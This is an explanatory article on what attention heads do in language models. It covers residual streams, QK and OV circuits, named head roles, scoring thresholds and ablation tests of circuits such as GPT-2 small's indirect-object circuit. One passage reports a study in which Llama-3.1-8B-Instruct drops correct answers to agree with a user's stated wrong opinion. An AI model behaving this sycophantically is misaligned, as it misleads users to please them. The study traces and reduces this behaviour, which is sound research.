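# What attention heads do in language models, and how much of it has been explained

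## What an attention head is and what it means to explain one

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Heads are the only components that can carry information from one position in a text to another. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a model needs them to bring what it has stored at "Tower" to "in". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have studied what individual heads do and named the roles they keep finding. How much of a model these roles explain depends heavily on what counts as an explanation.

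### Tokens and the residual stream

Before text enters the network, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed, at about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test case. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position.

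Each layer has two parts. The first is an attention layer, which consists of several heads that work in parallel. The second is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position independently. Both parts compute an update and add it to the stream, so the stream after any layer equals the original embedding plus the outputs of every attention layer and MLP up to that point. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these become probabilities for the next token. In GPT-type models, information only moves forwards, so the vector at position 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50.

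*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a component in layer 20 can read what a component in layer 3 wrote. Because every component only adds to the stream, an analyst can separate one head's contribution from all the others. Standard code joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which obscures this separation but is mathematically equivalent to running each head alone and summing the outputs. Layer normalisation complicates the analysis by rescaling the vector before each component reads it. For a fixed input, this is close to multiplying by a constant, and most analyses treat it that way.

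GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has about seven times as many. Mistral-7B, for example, has 1,024, all of which Oskin (2026) examined in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. Even a perfect explanation of every head would leave most of a standard transformer's weights unexplained, because MLPs hold about two thirds of its parameters.

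### One head, step by step

At every position, the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. These vectors are short, with 64 entries each in GPT-2 small. The query at the current position works as a search pattern, which the head compares with the key at each earlier position. To compute the attention score for each pair, the head takes the dot product of the query and key (multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector.

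A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, expands the average back to the full width of the stream. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, the attention pattern is A = softmax(QᵀK / √d_head) and the head's update is W_O V Aᵀ.

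Suppose a query has dot products of 32, 8 and 0 with the keys of three earlier tokens. This example ignores the current token, which a head can also attend to. With a head size of 64 the divisor is 8, so the scores are 4, 1 and 0. The value vectors in the table are invented and have two entries instead of 64.

| Earlier token | Score | e to the score | Attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 54.60 | 0.94 | (2, 0) |
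| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.05 | (0, 4) |
| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (1, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (1.89, 0.20), which W_O maps into the stream at the current position. Nearly all of the sum comes from the first token, although the second token's value vector is larger.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 104, 101 and 100 give the same weights as scores of 4, 1 and 0, and a token that scores 3 higher than another always gets about 20 times the weight. The weights must also sum to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In that case, heads tend to attend to a default token, usually the first, whose value vector is small. A strong line on an attention map may therefore show a head that is moving almost no information, so Elhage and colleagues scale each attention weight by the size of the value vector before they read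 a map.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The score between two positions depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and what the head writes after attending to a position depends on W_O and W_V only through their product. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, so there is little reason to expect their individual entries to have a readable meaning.

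The same paper uses a thought experiment to show that the two circuits are separable. We run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the attention patterns computed by the QK circuits are fixed and only the OV circuits remain.

This separation causes errors. The current token influences which positions the head attends to, but not what the head copies from them. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of one-layer models.

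A head's role includes both where it attends and what it writes. "Attends to the previous token" describes only the QK circuit. Two heads can have the same attention pattern and opposite effects, with one raising the logit of the token it attends to and the other lowering it. In newer designs such as grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each still has its own queries and attention pattern.

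### How one head feeds another

A head reads from a stream that already contains the output of earlier heads. Researchers call this composition, and it can enter through the query, the key or the value. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates all of these with the Eiffel Tower:

- Q-composition: in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", an earlier component registers "located" and adds a signal at "in" that a place name should follow. This signal becomes part of the query.
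- K-composition: an earlier component marks "Tower" as the last token of a proper noun, and a later head finds the position through that mark.
- V-composition: earlier layers have attached "is in Paris" to the position of "Tower", and the head moves this information to "in".

K-composition is also the mechanism behind induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text.

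Composition can hide why a head attends where it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses a visualisation tool of the same name to study heads in Anthropic's production model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The researchers traced this to an earlier head, which had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia-related information at the position of "a", where the later head's key picked it up. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. After a few layers, then, the word at a position is a poor guide to what the model has stored there, so describing a head's role only in terms of tokens can miss what it responds to.

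GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 possible connections from one head to another in a later layer. Mistral-7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has about half a million. Most of these pairs probably do not interact in any important way. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only significant composition was from one first-layer head to some of the second-layer heads.

### Tools for testing a claim about a head

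Ablation means replacing a component's output and measuring what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt, and the choice affects the result. If an activation always lies between 100 and 102, the rest of the model may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero will do damage that has little to do with the information it carries. A small effect doesn't necessarily mean the component was unimportant, since later components sometimes make up for the missing one.

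The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which converts the activation there into a next-token prediction. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, warns that the result shows what information is present at that layer, not what the model will output or what later layers will use. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out of the top predictions by the final layer. Applying the same operation to a single head's output gives the head's direct contribution to each logit, but leaves out any effect that passes through later components.

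KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an original distribution P and an altered distribution Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), and it equals zero only when the two are identical. If a model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1, and an ablation changes both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so a reported figure is ambiguous unless the direction is stated.

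A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. These entries, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept where a single neuron responds to several. Barez and colleagues note that attention outputs are the least studied of the activations to which SAEs are usually applied.

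### Does it matter, what does it do here, what does it do everywhere

People who say that they have explained a head may have answered quite different questions.

Ablation tests whether a head matters, but only for a given behaviour and a given set of texts. Barez and colleagues break this causal claim down further, calling a component necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, sufficient if the behaviour survives with only that component running, and specific if interventions on it leave other behaviours unchanged. They treat completeness, or how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, as a separate dimension. A head whose output every prediction relies on would be necessary for any task without being specific to it. None of these measurements describes what the head does.

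Researchers can explain a head by describing what it does on one task. They choose a narrow family of prompts and trace which positions the head reads and what it writes. These studies produce the clearest descriptions available, partly because the prompts exclude everything else the head might do.

Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work at Anthropic had identified as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. On a broad sample of text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question, so the original label, though correct for that task, was too narrow to describe the head. Their best guess is that the head helps the model repeat earlier content that it has marked as relevant, and that selecting an answer is one instance of this, but they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

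A polysemantic head performs several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues found an example in a head that earlier work had studied because it computes the width of a line of text. The head also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". No single phrase describes all these jobs, and a study confined to line breaks would have found only one of them.

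An explanation also has to be short enough for a person to grasp. For a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could write out the QK and OV circuits in full as tables over the vocabulary, but a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared this to having a large database and knowing what a query to it means, where the algorithm is fully understood but nobody can keep all the contents in mind. A useful description of a head's role has to compress those tables and still predict the head's behaviour on text the researcher has not looked at.

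### A few named roles, many undescribed heads

Since the early studies, researchers have found that a small number of roles recur among attention heads, and that most heads have no complete description. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) reported an early version of this from machine translation in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. The most important heads played consistent and often linguistically interpretable roles, and pruning removed these specialised heads last. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the English–Russian encoder lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15 points. The encoder could therefore do without most of its heads, but this result gives little evidence of what those heads were doing.

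*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that particular heads specialise and many others are redundant, along with newer findings that a head's effect can depend on its context and on the other heads. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B gives similar evidence for a larger model. It sorted each head's attention, excluding attention to default tokens, into twelve simple operations and classed just one head as near-pure. However, the categories depend mostly on the attended token's position, and the texts were novels. A head that follows one compact rule about meaning but finds matches at many distances would count as diffuse in such a census, even if it could be described well.

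## The recognised head roles and the tests that identify them

When researchers give a head a role, they usually mean that it scored highly on one test. Some tests record only where the head attends. Others compute from the weights what the head would write if it attended to a given token, without checking whether it attends to that token in real text. A few replace the head's output during a run and measure how the model's answer changes. The same head can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it helps to know which test a label is based on.

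### Roles defined by where a head attends

Suppose a model has read the tokens "blue seven door blue" and must predict the next one. Heads in three well-known roles attend to different places from the last "blue".

| Role | Attends from the last "blue" to |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "door", the token just before |
| Duplicate-token head | "blue", the earlier copy of the same token |
| Induction head | "seven", the token that followed "blue" last time |

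Elhage and colleagues (2021) described previous-token heads, which write information about the preceding token into the residual stream at the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) scores these heads by running the model on ordinary text and averaging the attention that each token gives to the one before it.

Induction heads also date from the 2021 work, which found them in two-layer models without MLPs. They depend on an earlier previous-token head. In the example, the pair works as follows:

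1. At "seven", the previous-token head attends to the first "blue" and writes a signal that the preceding token was "blue". At "door", it writes that the preceding token was "seven".
2. At the second "blue", the induction head forms a query that matches positions whose preceding token was "blue". Only the key at "seven" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "seven" into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit of "seven" as the next token.

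The second step uses K-composition. A one-layer model cannot do this, because a head computes each attention score from just two positions. Without the earlier head's signal, the key at "seven" would contain nothing about the "blue" before it.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They chose random tokens because a head that attends to plausible next words could pass the test on ordinary text.

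The induction score measures the first property. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) computes a version of it on sequences of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. The score is the sum of the attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁ over i from 1 to 50, divided by the total attention so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 sequences.

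In the shorter sequence "blue seven door blue seven door", suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention from the second "blue" on the first "seven", and 0.8 from the second "seven" on the first "door". From the second "door", it puts 0.7 on the second "blue", the token that followed "door" the first time. The head's induction score is the average of these three values, 0.8.

Copying requires a separate test because the induction score depends only on the QK circuit. Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into logits. They subtract the average logit, ignore tokens with below-average logits, and calculate the share of the remaining increase that goes to the token the head attends to. They then rescale this share to run from −1 to 1. Heads vary continuously on both scores, although a clear subset scores much higher than chance on each.

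Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named duplicate-token heads while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the bread to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and appear to write the position of the first. These heads also attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token when the input was random tokens. The evidence for what the heads write is weaker, since Wang and colleagues did not check whether the OV matrix copies position information.

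The same circuit contains two induction heads that pass both of the usual tests. At the second "John", they attend to the token after the first "John", as usual. But later heads use their output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where, instead of as a prediction of the next token, so their role in these sentences can't be inferred from the induction label, even though the label is correct.

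### Different heads under one induction label

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5 (heads 1 and 5, counting from zero). L5H5 needs only one matching token. After "seven blue door … nine blue", it attends to "door" because "door" followed the earlier "blue". L5H1 responds mostly when at least two tokens match, as in "seven blue door … seven blue".

Researchers first suspected this division between L5H1 and L5H5 from SAE features that the two heads write. They then tested it without the SAE on sequences of random tokens, varying the length of the matching passage. Both heads' induction scores rose with longer matches, but L5H1's jumped once two or more tokens matched. L5H1's direct contribution to the correct next token also jumped, while L5H5's stayed roughly constant. The researchers then altered long matches from ordinary text so that only one token still matched.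 L5H1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at about 0.45. They also found signs of the same division in GPT-2 medium.

The standard induction score cannot distinguish a head that requires a long match from one that doesn't. In a repeated block of 50 random tokens, every position after the first ends a match of at least two tokens, so both heads do equally well.

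Matching can also be looser than the score allows for. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that completes patterns in poetry by rhyme. From "gleam" at the end of a line, it attended to the line break after "dream". When they broke the attention score down into pairs of features, the strongest pair had a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head's would, so only the matching was loose.

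Other heads in the same model matched words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Most of the literal copying took place in early layers and the looser matching in middle layers. Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens, but the score still counts only identical tokens as a match, so a head with a low score may still perform induction in this broader sense.

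### Roles defined by what a head writes

Name movers produce the answer in the sentence about Mary and John. From the final token, they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which that name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%.

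The copy score assumes that the head attends fully to the name, so it cannot explain why these heads choose "Mary" over "John". That choice depends on the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"), which attend from the final token to the second "John" and write into the name movers' queries. Their output contains information about both the name to avoid and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has more effect. Because S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, a test of direct contributions to the logits would largely miss them.

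Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the logits of those names. They scored these negative name movers by repeating the copy test with the sign of the OV matrix flipped. The two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculate that such heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Copy suppression, in which a head makes the model less likely to predict a token that has already appeared, is a more general form of this role.

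A successor head writes the next item in a sequence instead of copying the one it attends to, so attending to "Monday" makes "Tuesday" more likely, and attending to "first" makes "second" more likely. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

The test for successor heads uses eight lists, which include the numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. It runs each token's embedding through the first MLP, then the head's OV matrix, then the unembedding. This calculation is the effective OV circuit, W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E). The head succeeds on "Monday" if the output gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. The successor score is the proportion of tokens on which the head succeeds, and a head counts as a successor head if its score is above one half.

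Gould and colleagues also worked out part of the mechanism. They trained an SAE on the first MLP's output for these tokens and found features that correspond to the last digit of a token's place in its list. A single feature is active on "2", "32", "172", "February" and "second". When they fed only such a feature into a successor head, the output favoured numbers whose last digit was one higher. This suggests the head relies largely on a representation shared between lists, so it doesn't need to store every pair separately.

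The test compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head could pass while raising the score of an unrelated word even more. It also doesn't check whether the head attends to "Monday" in a real sentence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) instead used attention to look for successor heads in three models that complete such sequences correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In two of them, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the top candidates gave at least 78% of their attention to the current token, as expected of a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday".

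In the third, Pythia 1B, the top candidate was L3H5, which gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* takes this as evidence that Pythia's mechanism has a different structure. But a head chosen by an attention test alone may be the wrong one, and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, lists L3H5 as the model's previous-token head. Computing the successor score for L3H5 would test this directly.

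### Roles defined by their effect on a task

Some heads write information about a task rather than a particular token. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with several worked examples, such as words followed by their antonyms, and a final word for the model to complete. They looked for heads whose output told the model which task to perform, and identified them in three steps:

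1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, and record the average output of the head.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer show a consistent task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from the first step, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes.

The function-vector score for a head is P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by its average) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt), averaged over prompts and tasks. If a model gives the right antonym a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt, and 0.16 when the head's output is replaced, the score on that prompt is 0.06.

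In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the highest scores. These attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs on a task is that task's function vector. On prompts with no examples, adding this vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vectors often encode words that would be suitable answers, but these words were not enough to reconstruct the vectors' effect.

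Function-vector heads attend to much the same places as induction heads when the prompt consists of examples, though not all of them show the induction pattern on other repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two roles as explanations of learning from examples by calculating a function-vector score and an induction score for every head in 12 models. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The two abilities are still correlated, because the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

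Retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues identified in 2024, copy facts out of long texts. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues use Wu and colleagues' test in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They insert a sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. Each time the model outputs a token from the needle, they count a hit if the head attends most strongly to that token in the text. The head's retrieval score is the number of hits divided by the number of tokens in the needle, averaged over 600 combinations of needle, text length and position.

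This score measures attention while the model is copying correctly, so it does not by itself show that the head causes the copying. Researchers test that separately by masking the heads. The usual cut-off of 0.01 is also low, since a head qualifies with an average of one hit per hundred needle tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, 183 of the 1,024 heads reached the cut-off in at least one of five languages, as did 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5 7B.

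Patel and colleagues added a variant for translation, the retrieval-transition head. In the test, the needle is in one language and the answer in another, and a head scores a hit when it attends most strongly to the source word that the output token translates. Only 3% to 8% of heads in Qwen2.5 7B scored above 0.1. The strongest were mainly in the middle layers, whereas many of the strongest retrieval heads were near the end of the network. In English, only two heads were in the top 15 for both roles.

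A causal test can separate heads that have similar effects on the answer, as it did for a role described in 2026. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They took a head's output from the run without the opinion and inserted it into the run with the opinion. The opinion changes the logit difference between the correct answer and the user's answer, and the score is the fraction of that change that the swap reverses. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

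Many heads in the later layers scored highly, but these might only retrieve whatever answer the model has already reached. To identify such heads, Chen and colleagues ran a second comparison, in which they stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two answer options. The late heads responded to both the opinion and the swap. A set of heads before layer 17 responded mainly to the opinion, and the researchers called these opinion heads. On questions selected because the opinion changed the model's answer, replacing the output of the four strongest opinion heads reduced how often the model adopted the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%.

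An opinion head appears to write a reference to the user's preferred option, which later heads use to retrieve the answer. When Chen and colleagues moved its output to an unrelated question, where the reference had little to refer to, the first question's answer became only slightly more likely. The effect was about a fifth as large as when they moved the output of an answer-retrieval head.

### Sorting the roles, and newer additions

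By 2024, there were enough named heads for Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, to organise them into four stages, which they based on an account of human problem-solving:

- **Knowledge recalling** covers heads that retrieve facts stored in the model's weights, along with some that make early guesses in multiple-choice questions.
- **In-context identification** covers heads that pick out information in the prompt, including previous-token, duplicate-token, retrieval and name-mover heads.
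- **Latent reasoning** covers induction, function-vector, successor and inhibition heads.
- **Expression preparation** covers heads that combine or amplify results shortly before output.

Most known heads fall into the middle two stages. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to researchers' interest in how models use context, so it is weak evidence about what the remaining heads do. The stages roughly follow the order of the layers, but they note that models can return to earlier stages in deep layers. The stages are also an interpretation of existing results, since there is no score for latent reasoning that would decide whether a new head belongs in that stage. Name movers, for example, count as in-context identification because they find names in the prompt, though their main effect is on the final output.

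Researchers have since added more roles. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified heads in GPT-2 small that test whether a token has already appeared. Balogh compared sentences that repeat a word, such as "doctor", with versions that replace the second occurrence with a synonym or an unrelated word. The main score, selectivity, is the attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence divided by the attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. L0H1 scored 146, L0H5 scored 74 and L1H11 scored 53.

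Balogh compares these heads to Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is in a set and give more false positives as the set grows. L1H11 fits the comparison well. With five different tokens in the context, it wrongly responded to 62.7% of new tokens, and with 50 it responded to all of them. L0H5 stayed below 1% even with 180 tokens, so it must use a more precise method. These heads have the same attention pattern as duplicate-token heads, and Wang and colleagues had already seen their duplicate-token heads respond to repeats of random tokens. Balogh's work mainly adds a measure of how often the heads make mistakes.

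A fourth head, L3H0, had a selectivity of 51 and at first appeared to fit the Bloom filter formula. Balogh then held text length constant, and L3H0 responded to every new token regardless of how many different tokens came before. He concluded that it attends to all earlier content and removed it from the list. This may have been too strict, because a head that spread its attention over everything would not favour a repeated word's first occurrence by a factor of 51. A head that defaults to the first token when it finds no repeat could also fail the same control. L3H0 had earlier been labelled a duplicate-token head based on an inspection of its SAE features.

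Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 whose role, same-set suppression, concerns meaning rather than repetition. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, where some passages with strong attention were not about places. The label describes one thing the head does under controlled conditions, and the researchers do not present it as a full account.

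### How the threshold changes the list

All of these scores are continuous, so the number of heads with a given role depends on the threshold researchers choose. For induction heads, the choice changes the count substantially.

| Criterion | Model | Heads that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by induction score | GPT-2 small | about 3 of 144 |
| Balogh's classification | GPT-2 small | 16 of 144 |
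| Prefix-matching score of at least 0.3 | Llama-3-8B | about 3% of 1,024 |
| Top 5% for both prefix matching and copying | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 of 1,024 |
| Selectivity of at least 50× | Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 |
| Selectivity of at least 30× | Pythia 1B | 6 of 128 |
| Selectivity of at least 10× | Pythia 1B | 11 of 128 |

Yin and Steinhardt, following Todd and colleagues, use the top 2% of heads for each role to separate meaningful heads from a long tail that performs neither induction nor the function-vector mechanism. This cutoff makes the two roles easy to compare because both lists have the same length, but it fixes the number of heads in advance. GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads, will always have 24 induction heads by this criterion, and even a one-layer model, which cannot perform induction, would have some.

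The number of induction heads identified with a fixed cut-off can vary between models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, with the highest reaching 0.98. It does not require a copying score, on the grounds that less relevant heads can also copy well. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) does not require one either, and cites a pruning experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads from the lowest copying score to the highest. The model's total copying capacity fell almost steadily from the first heads onwards, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying.

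Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the copying test still matters. To check that their opinion heads were not simply induction heads, they counted a head as an induction head only if it scored above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 can pass each condition, but only seven passed both, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. Most heads with high prefix-matching scores therefore failed the copying condition. Some of these may still copy information that later layers use, since the test measures only direct effects on the logits. Both tests are worth keeping if the label is meant to describe what a head writes as well as where it attends.

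Xu uses a selectivity ratio, which divides a head's attention to the target position by 1/(T − k), the attention it would give that position if it spread its attention evenly. T is the number of tokens in the text and k is the number of target positions. With one target, a ratio of 50 corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.2 in a 256-token text but only about 0.02 in a text ten times as long, so the same threshold is easier to meet on longer texts.

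The published formula also cannot be the whole calculation, because it limits the ratio to about the number of tokens, and Xu reports values in the millions for some previous-token heads. He may have divided by the attention the head actually gives to other positions, which can be close to zero. In that case, a ratio of 50 does not correspond to any particular attention weight, and researchers who want to reuse the threshold should check the code first.

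Xu applies the ratio to six attention patterns: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self and local. He labels each head with the pattern that has the highest ratio, if that ratio is at least 30. This works poorly in models where most heads attend mainly to the first token, because a head that also performs induction may be labelled a first-token head. For those models, he tests each role separately and allows a head to have several.

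To choose a threshold for induction, Xu removed heads from Pythia 410M and found that removing all those with a ratio above 50× reduced performance on the induction test to zero. In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50× accounted for 94% of the effect he measured, although the model scored only about 4% on the test to begin with. He also used random target positions to estimate how high the ratio can rise by chance. In Pythia 1B, 33 heads, about a quarter of the total, exceeded this level, compared with the three above 50×. He therefore recommends 2× for shortlisting heads and 50× for claiming that a head belongs to the circuit.

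## Checking that the named heads carry the behaviour

A role score shows that a head can do something, such as copy a name or match a repeated token, but not that the model relies on that head to perform a task. To test whether it does, researchers disable the heads that have the role and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. On several simple tasks, a small share of heads carries most of the behaviour, but the share is much larger for mathematics. This test can understate a head's importance, because other components make up for the loss.

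### How to run the test

An ablation experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a task and a metric that shows how well the model performs it.
2. Choose what will replace each removed head's output: zero, its average output, or its output on another prompt (resample ablation).
3. Remove the candidate heads and measure the change in the metric.
4. Remove the same number of randomly chosen heads and compare.
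5. Repeat the removal on a task or text that should not need these heads.

A common metric is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. A difference of 3.56 between "Mary" and "John" means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss a partial loss of the behaviour. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, generally prefer logit differences because they may be better at detecting components that work against the correct answer. They use a difference in probability instead when a prompt has several right answers. For example, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" can end in any two digits above 32.

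When researchers ablate a head, the choice of what replaces its output matters as much as the choice of metric. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, so they used average outputs instead. An average removes only the information that varies between the prompts used to compute it. Every sentence in their task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

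Layers differ in importance, so the random heads should come from the same layers as the candidates. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* follows this rule by removing three random heads from layer 24 as a control for three induction heads removed from that layer. The last step, testing on an unrelated task, identifies heads that matter to everything the model does.

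Researchers also run the reverse test, keeping the candidate heads, removing all the others, and checking whether the model can still do the task. If it can, they call the circuit faithful.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the standard example, from 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John" in sentences where John gives something to Mary. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

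To find the heads responsible, they developed path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but, along one chosen route, replaced a head's output with its output from the version with three different names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered. They began with the heads that affect the logits directly, which turned out to be the name movers, then looked for the heads that influence the name movers' queries, and continued back towards the input.

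| Class | Heads | What they do in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | Signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 2 | Send the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
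| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144. The three not counted in the table are weaker members of the duplicate-token and induction classes. Each head matters only at certain positions, so the circuit uses 1.1% of the possible head-position pairs.

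When Wang and colleagues ablated every other head, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. This figure covers attention only, because they left all the MLPs running. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the circuit does not describe.

A high faithfulness score is also weak evidence that the list of heads is right. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head version. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and can succeed with either one. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, although the model uses both.

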